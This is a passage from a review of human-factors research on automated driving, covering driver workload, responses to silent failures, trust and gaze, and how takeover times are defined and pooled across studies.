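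The reaction-time measure is usually a detection response task. Every three to five seconds the driver sees a light, hears a sound or feels a vibration, and presses a button. A slow response is meant to indicate that driving leaves little spare mental capacity, but a bored driver may also respond slowly. Nine of the ten behavioural results in Vasta and Biondi's analysis came from this task, so their average of −0.13 doesn't show that supervising is harder than driving.

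Body measures have a similar problem, since excitement or fatigue, as well as effort, can change a person's heart rate. Questionnaires record how hard the work feels, which may not match how much capacity it uses. Stapel and colleagues (2019) collected workload ratings and detection-task results from 16 drivers on Dutch roads. Drivers who already knew the automation rated Level 2 as less demanding than manual driving, while newcomers rated the two about equal. Both groups did worse on the detection task at Level 2 than in manual driving. The Department for Transport takes this as a sign that drivers may misjudge their own workload, but boredom could also explain it.

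Questionnaire answers also depend on whether the driver has a second task. When drivers had one in both modes, they rated manual driving as 0.58 standard deviations more demanding than supervising the automation. Without a second task, the difference was 0.06. People seem to find supervising about as demanding as driving, but easier to combine with another task.

Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers look away and take up other tasks to relieve the boredom of supervising. This fits the finding that workload stays steady while drivers look away from the road, since the other tasks would make up for any drop in workload. It remains a hypothesis because the analysis pooled no measure of boredom.

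### What happens when drivers lose sight of the road

Louw and Merat (2017), in *Are you in the loop?*, studied how quickly drivers recover when they look back at the road after looking away, using the simulated fog that Louw's thesis also describes. They put 60 drivers in the Leeds simulator, in four groups of 15. During automated driving, one group had a clear view, one saw the road through light fog, and one had heavy fog that hid it completely. The fourth had heavy fog with quiz questions on top of it, which they answered aloud.

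Each automated drive had six rounds. The car drove itself for 30 seconds with a clear view, and then fog came down for about a minute and a half. When the fog lifted, a tone and a flashing yellow symbol signalled that the system was uncertain. Three seconds later the car in front sped up, changed lanes or, in two of the rounds, braked hard enough to cause a crash if the driver did nothing.

Before the fog, drivers looked around more than they did in manual driving. The standard deviation of their horizontal gaze was 8.35 degrees, compared with 6.92. Drivers in light fog then kept their eyes almost entirely on the road centre, presumably because they could see just enough of the road to be concerned. Those in heavy fog looked back and forth between the hidden road and the dashboard.

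Louw and Merat found no difference in gaze dispersion between the groups, or between automated and manual driving, in the three seconds after the view returned. But an average over three seconds can hide a brief delay. In *Were they in the loop during automated driving?*, Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2017) analysed each second separately, with 75 drivers and an extra group who did a spoken memory task with a clear view. Drivers who had been in heavy fog, with or without the quiz, looked at the road centre less than the others in the first second, but the difference was gone by the next second.

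Nineteen of the 75 drivers crashed the first time the car in front braked, including five of the 15 who had seen the road all along with nothing else to do. We therefore can't conclude that drivers need about a second to get back into the loop. The number of crashes did not differ significantly between the groups, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the conditions was safer.

In each of the first two seconds after the alert, about half of the crashing drivers' fixations were on the road centre, compared with 70.5% and then 84% for the drivers who avoided a crash. In the third second, the crashing drivers' share rose to 97%, while the others' fell to 71%. The drivers who crashed were therefore looking straight ahead by the time the car in front braked.

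Louw and colleagues suggest that these drivers were surprised, or trusted the system to deal with the danger. The experiment can't establish that the late shift of gaze caused the crashes, because there were only 19 and it didn't control where each driver looked. It does show that drivers can look back at the road well before they are ready to act. Only four people crashed in the second emergency, so most of them seem to have learned from the first what the alert meant.

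### Failures without a warning

These drivers at least had a tone to warn them that something might be wrong. Hussain, Large and Harvey define a silent failure as one in which the system cannot operate properly but doesn't detect the problem, so it gives no alert. For example, a lane-keeping system might lose one edge of the lane and start following another road marking. Tests of real cars in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that some systems missed irregular stationary obstacles without giving an effective warning. Others had trouble steering through tight bends and could suddenly switch off there.

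Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how quickly people notice steering failures that happen without warning. Their drivers supervised a simulated car on a bend in 15-second trials. At some point in each trial, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little and drifted towards the edge of the road. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The researchers described each failure by its time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to leave the lane if nobody acted.

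Drivers responded later to slower drifts, but not so much later that they used up all the extra time. For every additional second before the car would leave the lane, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond and had 0.36 seconds more to spare. The fitted line is:

time to spare = 0.33 + 0.36 × time to lane crossing

When the car would have left the lane after 4.7 seconds, the average driver took over after about 2.7 seconds, with 2 seconds left. Drivers may respond to error that builds up over time, in which case a small drift would have to last longer than a large one before they act.

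In some trials the drivers also had to listen for certain letters and count them. This cut their remaining time by about 0.1 seconds and, at the same level of urgency, made their steering corrections about 12% smaller. The car left the road in only 0.25% of all trials, but Mole and colleagues predict high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures because response times varied so much. About 61% of the predicted variation was between attempts by the same person and only 35% was between people, so choosing drivers with quick reactions would not solve the problem.

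These results are close to a best case. The drivers had only one task, they did it for 15 seconds at a time, and the car drifted at least slightly in every trial.

Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, made the failures harder to spot. Their 30 drivers travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) on a simulated motorway, with hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. The system switched itself off six times in each of two drives of about 12 minutes. Each time, the steering wheel moved by only 0.2 degrees and the dashboard symbol changed without a sound. In both drives they read words aloud from roadside signs, which kept them looking at the road. In one drive they also searched for arrows on a touchscreen.

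All the drivers eventually noticed every failure, but when doing the arrows task they took longer to take over and left their lane more often. This is direct evidence that looking at the road matters. A driver looking at a touchscreen can feel the car drift, but has to look up to judge how far it has gone and where it is safe to steer.

The drivers detected 100% of the failures, but they knew in advance that the system would fail, and failures came every one to three minutes. An owner whose Level 2 system rarely fails would be far less prepared. However, the instructions told the drivers not to look out for failures and to concentrate on their arrows score, which probably made the arrows more distracting than a task drivers would choose for themselves.

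### Eyes on the threat and hands on the wheel

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) came closer to an owner's experience in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* by using real cars on a test track. In three experiments, 106 drivers supervised automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and some drivers received reminders when they stopped supervising properly.

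The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the path ahead and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The drivers had expected the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act, and that neither looking at the threat nor holding the wheel guarantees this understanding.

The 28% figure may not predict what would happen on real roads. It combines the car and the bag, and a driver might reasonably decide not to brake for a bag. People on a test track may also assume that the researchers will keep them safe. Still, it is hard to dismiss the basic result that some drivers hit an object they had in view, which suggests that looking is not enough.

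The stalled car 300 metres ahead shows how a watchful driver can get into this position. At 108 km/h, a system that brakes gently can wait five seconds before it starts. Until then, the driver's car may behave the same way whether or not the system has detected the stalled car. After that, the driver has just over three seconds to realise that their own car isn't slowing down, stop expecting it to, and brake hard. Someone driving manually knows from the start that they have to brake.

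Drivers also become less effective at watching the road over time. The Department for Transport describes a simulator experiment by Greenlee and colleagues (2022) in which drivers had to tell dangerously stopped vehicles from safely stopped ones. Level 2 drivers got worse at this during the drive. Towards the end they increasingly reported hazards that weren't there, whereas manual drivers made fewer false alarms as time passed. A camera that checks only where drivers are looking could miss this decline.

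A driver has to look at the road to notice a silent failure in time, but must also recognise the danger, doubt that the system will handle it, and act while there is still room to avoid it.

### Older findings and newer cars

The Department for Transport's March 2026 review reaches a similar conclusion about attention. It covers 59 studies selected from 6,210 papers, with priority given to real-world studies. Of the 59, 30 were in real-world driving and 21 in simulators. The review includes some of the same experiments as Vasta and Biondi's, such as Gaspar and Carney's, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

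The review also suggests why some of the results conflict. The studies that found drivers just as engaged at Level 2 as in manual driving all used people who were new to the system. The novelty and the knowledge that they were on a real road may have kept them alert.

The Department warns policymakers not to rely too heavily on this research when they regulate newer systems. Its main concern is what it calls Driver Controlled Assistance Systems, which manage steering and speed for extended periods, especially those that can start a manoeuvre without the driver's input. A driver who has to approve a lane change has a reason to check the mirrors first. That reason disappears if the car changes lanes by itself, even though the driver is still responsible for the result.

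Hands-free driving may widen the gap further. In a French simulator study by Cahour and colleagues (2021), people driving with their hands off the wheel felt less attentive, responded later and strayed further into other lanes than those with their hands on it.

The older findings could therefore understate the problem in newer cars. They could also overstate it if the newer systems make fewer mistakes or are better at getting drivers to look up. The Department calls for long-term studies of people using these systems in everyday driving. Many existing studies cover a single drive, which is too short to show how people supervise a car once they have stopped expecting it to make mistakes.

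## How trust forms and how it changes monitoring

In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. High-trust drivers generally responded later than low-trust drivers, or not at all. This raises the question of how people come to trust a car, and whether those who trust it check on it less.

### What trust means

The most widely used definition of trust comes from Lee and See (2004), according to *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview of theory and methods. They define it as the attitude that an agent, here the car, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The driver can't be sure what the car will do, and could get hurt if it does the wrong thing.

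Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the system on or reading while it drives. The two often go together, but a busy driver may rely on a system they don't much trust, and someone who trusts it may still drive by hand for fun. Trust calibration is the match between how far a driver trusts a system and what the system can do. Drivers may misuse a system if they overtrust it, or switch off one that would have helped if they undertrust it. Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away from the road, so looking away is not always a sign of overtrust.

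Whether a driver's trust is well calibrated depends on the situation. Suppose a car has followed moving traffic faultlessly for 10,000 km but often fails to detect stationary vehicles. The driver's high trust is justified until a stalled car appears ahead. For this reason, *Trust in automated vehicles* recommends measuring experience by the range of situations a driver has met, not by distance or hours.

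### Trust before and after the first drive

Hoff and Bashir (2015) distinguish a person's general tendency to trust automation from trust based on what that person has learned about a particular system. Drivers learn some of this before the first drive, from manuals or advertising, and some by using the system. Trust also varies from moment to moment, for example with the weather or the driver's self-confidence.

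Beggiato and colleagues (2015) studied how trust in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, grows through use. Fifteen people who had never used the system read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth.

What people learn about a system beforehand can change this pattern. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* describes an experiment in which people drove 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks with the same adaptive cruise control. One group first received a correct description of the system, another a description that left out some of its problems, and a third a description that included problems that never occurred. Trust grew steadily in the group with the correct description. It also grew in the group told of problems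 that never occurred, but from a lower starting point. In the group with the incomplete description, trust kept falling and did not recover.

This is a good argument for telling drivers about a system's faults. But the drivers tended to forget problems they never experienced, so a warning in the manual may not be enough. Someone could read that the car may miss stationary vehicles, drive for a year without meeting one, and have forgotten the warning by the time they do.

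### Questionnaires and glances

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) used a shortened German version of a common scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. Participants rated five or seven statements from 1 ("I do not agree at all") to 7 ("I totally agree"), and the researchers paused the simulation each time for their answers.

A high score on a trust questionnaire shows that a driver trusts the system, but not that the trust is justified. Nobody can compare a trust score of 6 out of 7 with the share of stalled cars the system detects, so a questionnaire alone can't measure calibration. It also can't track trust from second to second. Asking a single question interrupts the drive less than a full questionnaire does, but *Trust in automated vehicles* advises doing this only when there is no alternative.

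An eye tracker can record continuously without interrupting the driver. Researchers use gaze to measure trust on the assumption that a driver who trusts the car has less reason to check on it.

Hergeth and colleagues (2016) tested this idea with 35 drivers in a simulator. While the car drove itself, the drivers worked on a visually demanding task, and the researchers measured how often the drivers looked up to monitor the automation. Drivers who reported more trust tended to look up less often. An increase in trust over the session also went with a decrease in monitoring. This fits the idea, although drivers were also getting used to the simulator and the task.

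Walker, Wang and colleagues, in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* (2019), added a measure of the skin's electrical activity, which rises when stress or excitement activates the sweat glands. They found that drivers with higher trust watched the road less, paid more attention to another task and had lower electrical activity in the skin. Gaze and skin activity together predicted trust ratings better than either did alone. A thesis, *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, compares drivers of a car that performed perfectly with drivers of one that performed poorly. Drivers trusted the perfect car more, and gaze was again related to trust. The thesis concludes that gaze is a reliable indicator of trust, but does not conclude the same about skin conductance.

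### Changing trust with an introduction

These studies show that trust and monitoring are correlated, but not that trust changes monitoring. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) came closer to testing this by giving two groups of drivers different introductions to the same Level 3 system, one meant to promote trust and the other to lower it. The 40 participants then took a 17-minute motorway drive with three situations. The first and last were harmless and taking over was optional, but in the second the driver had to take over to avoid a collision.

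The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the trust-promoted group looked less at the road and instruments and more at their other task. In the critical situation, they took 1.15 seconds longer to take over on average. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers about 35 metres in that time. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. If the groups were equal in size and the introduction made no difference, there would be about a 1% chance of all six crashes falling in the trust-promoted group.

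Körber and colleagues report in their summary that, in the harmless situations, the trust-promoted group had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the system. People who trust a system more should overrule it less, so the summary may be worded incorrectly. The results from the critical situation are clearer evidence.

Even in that experiment, the introductions may have changed more than trust, because a driver who has heard about a system's limits also knows what to look for and may be readier to act. FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article from a simulator company, suggests that small changes to driver training could help people rely on automation appropriately. The experiment supports the claim that introductions matter, but lower trust isn't always better, since the same cautious introduction might lead other drivers to switch off a system that drives more safely than they do.

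### Does trust recover after a failure?

These findings suggest that trust moves in a cycle. As the car drives faultlessly, the driver trusts it more and checks it less. Trust falls when something goes wrong and recovers after more faultless driving.

Kraus and colleagues tested how trust changes over this cycle. In their first experiment, 31 people with an average age of 24 used a Level 3 system while playing Tetris on a tablet. Everyone had a takeover request early in the drive and another at the end. Halfway through, one group had a malfunction, after which the car came to a safe stop by itself. Participants rated their trust after each of seven automatic overtaking manoeuvres. In the group without a malfunction, average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72.

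A second experiment, with 47 people, had malfunctions but no takeover requests. Some drivers learned in advance that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors. These drivers also experienced a malfunction during practice. The table gives average trust ratings before and after each event.

| Event | Before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
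| First takeover request | 5.52 | 5.28 | 5.52 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, not explained | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Second takeover request | 5.86 | 5.47 | 5.27 |

An unexplained malfunction lowered trust by about half a point, but trust had recovered by the next rating. Perhaps it recovered quickly because the malfunction did no harm, and it might have taken longer if the car had hit a barrier. After the second takeover request, trust kept falling, which Kraus and colleagues interpret as more lasting damage. But the experiment ended after one more rating, so trust may have recovered later.

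Explaining the malfunction beforehand seems to have prevented most of the drop in trust without lowering trust at the start. The evidence is thin, because the two groups that had malfunctions contained only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers looked for a drop in each group separately instead of comparing the drops directly. The group given the explanation had also practised with a malfunction, unlike the other group. Practice alone may not be enough to prevent the drop, however, since drivers in the first experiment had practised with a malfunction without learning its cause, and their trust still fell.

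Drivers' trust can recover after a malfunction without being well calibrated. They may have learned that the car can stop safely when it malfunctions, which is a good reason to trust it again, or they may have stopped thinking about the malfunction.

The experiments therefore support the claim that trust rises during faultless driving, falls after a failure and recovers if the failure was mild. Hergeth and colleagues' results also support the claim that drivers check less as their trust grows. But Kraus and colleagues used only questionnaires, so their results don't show whether drivers look up more after a failure and then gradually do so less again.

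### When gaze and trust come apart

The experiment by Cai and colleagues is a harder test of the idea that gaze reveals trust, because its 34 drivers had no other task to look at. The drivers used a Level 3 system on a simulated route with roadworks and traffic jams, then answered one question about their trust.

Trust did not predict how long or how often drivers looked at the road and its surroundings, whether they or the car were driving. But drivers with higher trust took longer to first look at the central mirror during automated driving. Cai and colleagues also conclude that higher trust reduced attention to the speedometer, but none of their speedometer results was statistically significant.

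Trust was most clearly linked to how long drivers looked at the car's tablet display, but the links are hard to interpret. Cai and colleagues report that drivers looked at it for longer as their trust increased. However, their model of automated driving has almost no straight-line trend and a positive squared term, which gives a U-shaped curve. On this curve, drivers with very low trust looked at the tablet about as long as those with very high trust, and drivers in between looked at it least. The tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. Distrustful drivers may have looked at it to check on the car, and trusting drivers because they had little else to do.

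Some of these links could also be due to chance. The researchers tested 78 trust effects and found eight significant, but about four would be significant by chance if trust had no effect.

The same drivers looked through the windscreen for about the same share of the time during automated driving as during manual driving. On average, drivers look at the road less at Level 2, so this result suggests that drivers look away partly because they have something else to look at. These drivers may have been looking at the scenery rather than the traffic, though, since the windscreen area included both.

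*Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective* (2019) reports a field experiment and a simulator experiment with passengers. In the simulator, driving style changed how much passengers trusted the car but not where they looked. The correlations between gaze and trust were smaller than in recent studies of drivers, perhaps because a passenger who spots a hazard can't do much about it.

Factors other than trust can also change how often a driver looks up. A bored driver may look away from the road without trusting the car. A driver may also look up less because the game on the tablet has become harder, or because the researchers have offered a prize for a high score, as Kraus and colleagues did. Looking away could also increase trust, since drivers who do so miss the car's small mistakes and have less reason to distrust it.

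Even a fairly strong correlation between trust and monitoring would be a poor basis for judging one driver's trust. At a correlation of −0.5, trust would account for only a quarter of the variation in monitoring. Gaze can help researchers compare groups that have the same task and instructions, but it can't be used on its own to determine whether a driver looked away because of trust, boredom or an interesting message.

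### Wrong beliefs, confused modes and product names

Trust depends partly on what drivers believe the system can do. In Kraus and colleagues' experiments, people who thought the car was more reliable also trusted it more, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.71. If those beliefs are wrong, trust can be too high even when the driver is reasonable.

The Department for Transport found that drivers often overestimate how well Level 2 systems handle bad weather and complex traffic. Overtrust and misunderstanding of what the systems can do were associated with misuse, such as using a mobile phone at the wheel. These beliefs may not cause the misuse, because people who want to use their phones may be more willing to believe that the car can cope.

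Drivers can also misunderstand which mode is active, which is called mode confusion. For example, they may believe that the car is steering when it is only controlling its speed. The Department reports that Level 2 drivers struggle with mode awareness, which makes it harder for them to understand the system's actions.

Mode confusion can be dangerous even when trust is well calibrated. A car might offer Level 3 in traffic jams and Level 2 at higher speeds. Its driver correctly trusts the Level 3 system and starts reading in a jam. When the traffic clears, the driver takes back control and switches on Level 2, then goes back to reading because the car is still steering itself. This driver needs to know which system is on, and telling them to trust automation less wouldn't solve that problem.

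Drivers seem to look for this information. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, a tablet showed whether automation was available and had the button for switching it on or off. Drivers spent about five times as large a share of their time looking at the tablet during transfers of control as during automated driving. A clear display could reduce confusion, but looking at it takes drivers' eyes off the road when they may need to take over.

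Product names and labels could add to the confusion. The Department warns that people often mislabel levels of automation, calling the same kind of driver-supervised system both "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". It says this can confuse drivers about what the system can do and what they must do themselves.

This risk is plausible, but the Department's warning does not measure how much names matter. Körber and colleagues' experiment offers indirect support, since different introductions to the same system changed how people watched the road and how many crashed. But a name is much shorter than an introduction, and drivers may stop thinking about it once they have used the car. To measure the effect of a name, researchers would have to give two groups the same car and instructions under different names, then compare what the drivers expect and how they watch the road.

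## From takeover request to first control input

In Körber and colleagues' study, more trusting drivers took 1.15 seconds longer to take over. Less trusting drivers also need some time to notice the takeover request and act on it. Researchers usually report the time for both steps as one number, the takeover time.

### What happens in a takeover

Suppose the Level 3 driver is texting when the car detects the stalled vehicle 300 metres ahead. A tone sounds and an icon lights up. The driver notices the tone and looks from the phone to the road, meanwhile putting down the phone and moving their hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake. Once looking at the road, the driver can find the stalled car, check the mirrors and choose between braking and changing lanes. The driver then makes the first deliberate press of the brake or turn of the wheel.

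Some of these steps overlap. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, describe two processes that run in parallel. In one, the driver gets physically ready to drive, which they call motor readiness. In the other, the driver takes in the scene, updates a mental picture of the traffic and selects an action. A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel before deciding which way to steer.

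The takeover continues after the first control input. ISO's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) models the transition as lasting until the car is fully stable again. Takeover time covers only the part up to the first input, so it doesn't measure how good that input was.

### When the clock starts and stops

ISO's model of the transition starts at the takeover request. If a tyre bursts and the system issues no request, the model starts at the failure that the driver can see or feel. A silent failure gives no such signal, so researchers have to choose a starting point.

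The end of takeover time is harder to define than the start. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines takeover time as the time from the start of the request to the driver's "significant intentional intervention". This excludes an accidental nudge as the driver's hand lands on the wheel, but an experimenter still has to decide how large a movement is significant.

The usual thresholds for a first control input are 2 degrees of steering-wheel angle or 10% of brake-pedal travel, whichever the driver reaches first. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) chose them in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* after looking at their own drivers' data. Smaller steering movements only kept the car steady, and lighter braking barely slowed it. At least eight later publications adopted the same thresholds. Other researchers count any input to the wheel or pedals, and BSI also counts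 pressing the switch that turns the automation off.

These choices can change the result greatly. In Zeeb and colleagues' experiment, drivers touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds on average but started braking only after 1.63 to 2.31 seconds, depending on the group. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017), a thesis that reviews 25 papers, lists the 1.14 seconds as the takeover time. The same figure is the thesis's average for drivers who had three seconds' warning, because the other four papers with that warning reported no takeover time. Anyone who relied on this average would think that drivers with three seconds' warning take control in just over a second.

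### An accident behind the car in front

Gold and colleagues' experiment set the pattern for much of the later work. They tested 32 BMW employees, with an average age of about 28, in a moving-base simulator. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the drivers worked on a visual task, half of them on a hand-held tablet and half on a display in the centre console. The researchers told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request.

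After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident. The takeover request sounded at the same moment, five seconds before the collision for half the drivers and seven seconds for the others. Each driver encountered the accident only once. The researchers later excluded four people because their attention to the accident had changed their reactions.

| Average time after the request | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
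|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |

Drivers given two extra seconds spent about one of them deciding before they braked, which left them about one more second to manoeuvre and avoid the accident. Gold and colleagues also say that braking came about a second before steering, but the average braking and steering times in the table are only 0.21 and 0.55 seconds apart. Not every driver both braked and steered, so the two sets of averages partly describe different people.

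A separate group drove the same route by hand, without a warning tone. When the accident came into view five seconds before the collision, they first acted after an average of 1.23 seconds. Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers react about twice as fast when they have been driving manually. That is plausible, since these drivers already had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But the average comes from only four drivers, after a fifth was excluded for acting before the accident was visible.

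### Which steps differ between drivers

Zeeb and colleagues studied which part of the takeover makes some drivers slower than others. They analysed data from 89 people in a moving-base simulator, recruited through the carmaker Daimler and with an average age of 42. The car followed an SUV at 120 km/h while the drivers used a rotary knob to type text or search the internet on a fixed screen.

The drivers first had two easy takeovers, each with 12 seconds available. Seven minutes after the second, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle 50 metres ahead of it. The system issued a takeover request and began to brake gently, which left between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds before a collision. A line of cars blocked the left lane, so the driver had to brake.

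Zeeb and colleagues grouped the drivers by two measures from the minute before the request: how often each driver looked at the screen, and the longest time he or she went without looking at the road. They used k-means clustering, a method that makes the members of each group as similar as possible, and called the resulting groups low, medium and high risk.

| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
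|---|---|---|---|
| Number of drivers | 33 | 36 | 20 |
| Longest time without looking at the road (average) | 8.6 s | 20.8 s | 44.4 s |
| Start of braking after the request (average) | 1.63 s | 1.86 s | 2.31 s |

On average, drivers first looked at the road after 0.69 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds. Neither time differed significantly between high-risk and low-risk drivers, but the high-risk drivers started braking significantly later, by 0.68 seconds, or about 20 metres at 108 km/h. They also crashed more often (45% against 15%), mostly into cars in the left lane.

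Zeeb and colleagues conclude that looking up and grasping the wheel are close to reflexes, while understanding the situation takes longer for someone who has barely looked at the road. This fits their data, but there is a simpler explanation for part of the difference. 27 of the 89 drivers were already looking at the road when the request came. The researchers excluded them from the comparison of first glances but not from the comparison of braking. If most of them were low-risk drivers, as seems likely, that group had a head start in braking.

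The task also made it easy to get physically ready, because nobody had a phone or tablet to put down. The conclusion that thinking, not movement, determines takeover time may therefore not apply to drivers who are holding something.

### Combining 129 studies

Gold and colleagues analysed 28 automated takeovers, and Zeeb and colleagues studied 89 drivers in one emergency, so neither experiment can show how takeover time varies across drivers, cars and roads. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the largest synthesis of its period, covers 520 average takeover times from 129 studies published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car.

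Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels about 82 metres in that time. The true overall average is probably somewhat higher, because these figures exclude drivers who never responded.

Zhang and colleagues included experiments at Level 2 and above only if drivers had their hands and feet off the controls. They excluded experiments in which drivers might have responded to either the takeover request or the hazard itself, such as Körber and colleagues' trust experiment, where the obstacle came into view three seconds before the request. They weighted every average equally, whether it came from 20 people or more than 100.

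One of the three analyses, the within-study analysis, compares two conditions of the same experiment, for example with and without other traffic, and averages the differences in seconds across studies. Because the rest of the experiment stays the same, the difference is good evidence of cause and effect. But each average is based on only 4 to 17 studies.

The between-study analysis uses the whole collection to look for correlations between average takeover times and 18 features of the experiments, such as the participants' age, the type of simulator and the urgency of the situation. This uses much more data, but the features often occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to identify. For example, drivers who faced a more complex decision tended to take over sooner, probably because researchers often put complex decisions into urgent scenarios, where drivers respond faster.

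A linear mixed-effects model deals with this by estimating the effects of several features at once, which lets researchers compare simple and complex decisions at the same urgency. "Mixed" means the model combines effects shared by all the studies with a separate adjustment for each study. If one laboratory's drivers were always slow, perhaps because of a quiet alarm, the adjustment accounts for this.

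The model predicts the natural logarithm of the takeover time. Adding to a logarithm is the same as multiplying the original number, so each feature makes the takeover longer or shorter by a percentage instead of a fixed number of seconds. For an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request and a visual task on a fixed screen, the model gives:

ln(takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 + 0.098 − 0.213 − 0.466 = 0.766

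The first number is the starting value, and the others stand for Level 3 or above, the visual task, the audible request and high urgency. Undoing the logarithm gives e^0.766, or 2.15 seconds. If the driver also has to take other road users into account, the model adds 0.182, which lengthens the time by 20%, to 2.58 seconds. When urgency is low, the same percentage increase would lengthen the takeover from 3.43 to about 4.1 seconds.

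### Practice, expectation, traffic and age

The within-study analysis gives these averages for three features that matter in almost any experiment:

| Comparison | Change in takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies, but the mixed model agrees |

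The test that Zhang and colleagues used could not have given a significant result with five studies, even if all five had found a difference in the same direction. The test depends partly on how many differences point the same way, and the probability that all five would do so by chance is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

The delay in traffic makes sense because drivers have to check for other vehicles before changing lanes. This delay may not always occur, since busy traffic could also keep drivers more alert before the request.

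Repetition has the largest effect of the three. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that all three methods support this effect, but repetition isn't among the 18 features in the other two analyses, so only the within-study comparisons support it. The effect still matters because 92 of the 129 studies used a within-subject design, in which drivers usually take over several times. Their averages therefore mix first takeovers with practised ones. An owner who has never had a takeover request may be about a second slower than a practised participant, in which time a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres.

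In Zeeb and colleagues' experiment, the emergency was each driver's third takeover. The first two, which were easy, may have made the drivers faster through practice, but may also have taught them to expect plenty of time. In a later experiment with 79 drivers, Zeeb and colleagues found that response times improved with practice and that the size of the improvement depended on the drivers' experience with assistance systems. These experiments held all their takeovers in a single session, so they don't show how much of the benefit remains if the next request comes six months later.

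Age has no consistent effect on takeover time, which is surprising because people's reactions generally slow as they get older. Six studies in the within-study analysis compared younger and older drivers, with average ages as far apart as 20 and 70, and found no clear difference. Adding age didn't improve the mixed model either. Across studies, older groups took slightly longer, but they also tended to take part in different kinds of experiments.

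Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious, perhaps by taking over promptly even when they don't have to or by getting less absorbed in another task. However, *Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 review of older drivers that found longer reaction times and less stable driving after the takeover. Zhang and colleagues recommend including people over 80 in studies, because their limitations may be harder to make up for.

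### Why the times spread so widely

The two ends of Zhang and colleagues' range of takeover times come from very different situations. Near the fast end, one experiment measured how quickly participants could press the brake pedal when a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. At the slow end, drivers had a 60-second countdown, so the 19.8 seconds they took to take over reflects when they chose to stop what they were doing.

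Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on manual driving between the ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. A driver with a minute to spare has no reason to rush, and taking the time to finish a sentence, adjust the seat and check the mirrors is probably more sensible. A long takeover time may therefore mean that the driver couldn't respond sooner or that the driver saw no need to.

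The same problem affects comparisons between groups. If older drivers take over as fast as younger ones, they may be equally able, or they may be less able but trying harder. To measure ability, researchers need an emergency in which everyone hurries, whereas measuring normal behavior requires a situation in which nobody needs to hurry. An average across both kinds of experiment, such as the 2.72 seconds, measures neither ability nor normal behavior.

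Takeover times are also right-skewed, meaning that most are fairly short and a few are very long. Drivers need about 0.7 seconds just to look at the road, which limits how fast they can respond, but nothing similar limits how slow they can be. A driver may miss the tone, drop the phone or look at the wrong car first. If nine drivers take 2 seconds and one takes 10 seconds, the average is 2.8 seconds, although nine of the ten were faster.

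Real data show the same pattern, but the skew is smaller. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median takeover time, the mean was about 12% higher than the median, the time by which half the drivers had taken over. Zhang and colleagues used this ratio to convert the medians of ten other studies into means. The skew is one reason to model the logarithm of takeover time, which shortens the long tail.

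Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average takeover time. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82, so the average gives some idea of how slow the slowest drivers will be. But it doesn't show how often a driver takes 15 seconds or doesn't respond at all, so Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe.

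### Taking over without a deadline

Many takeovers should be routine. ISO gives the example of a motorway system that reaches its exit and can tell the driver well in advance. In the second part of its report, ISO (2020) separates tests of these non-critical transitions from tests of takeovers at a system's limits. Most early experiments, however, studied emergencies.

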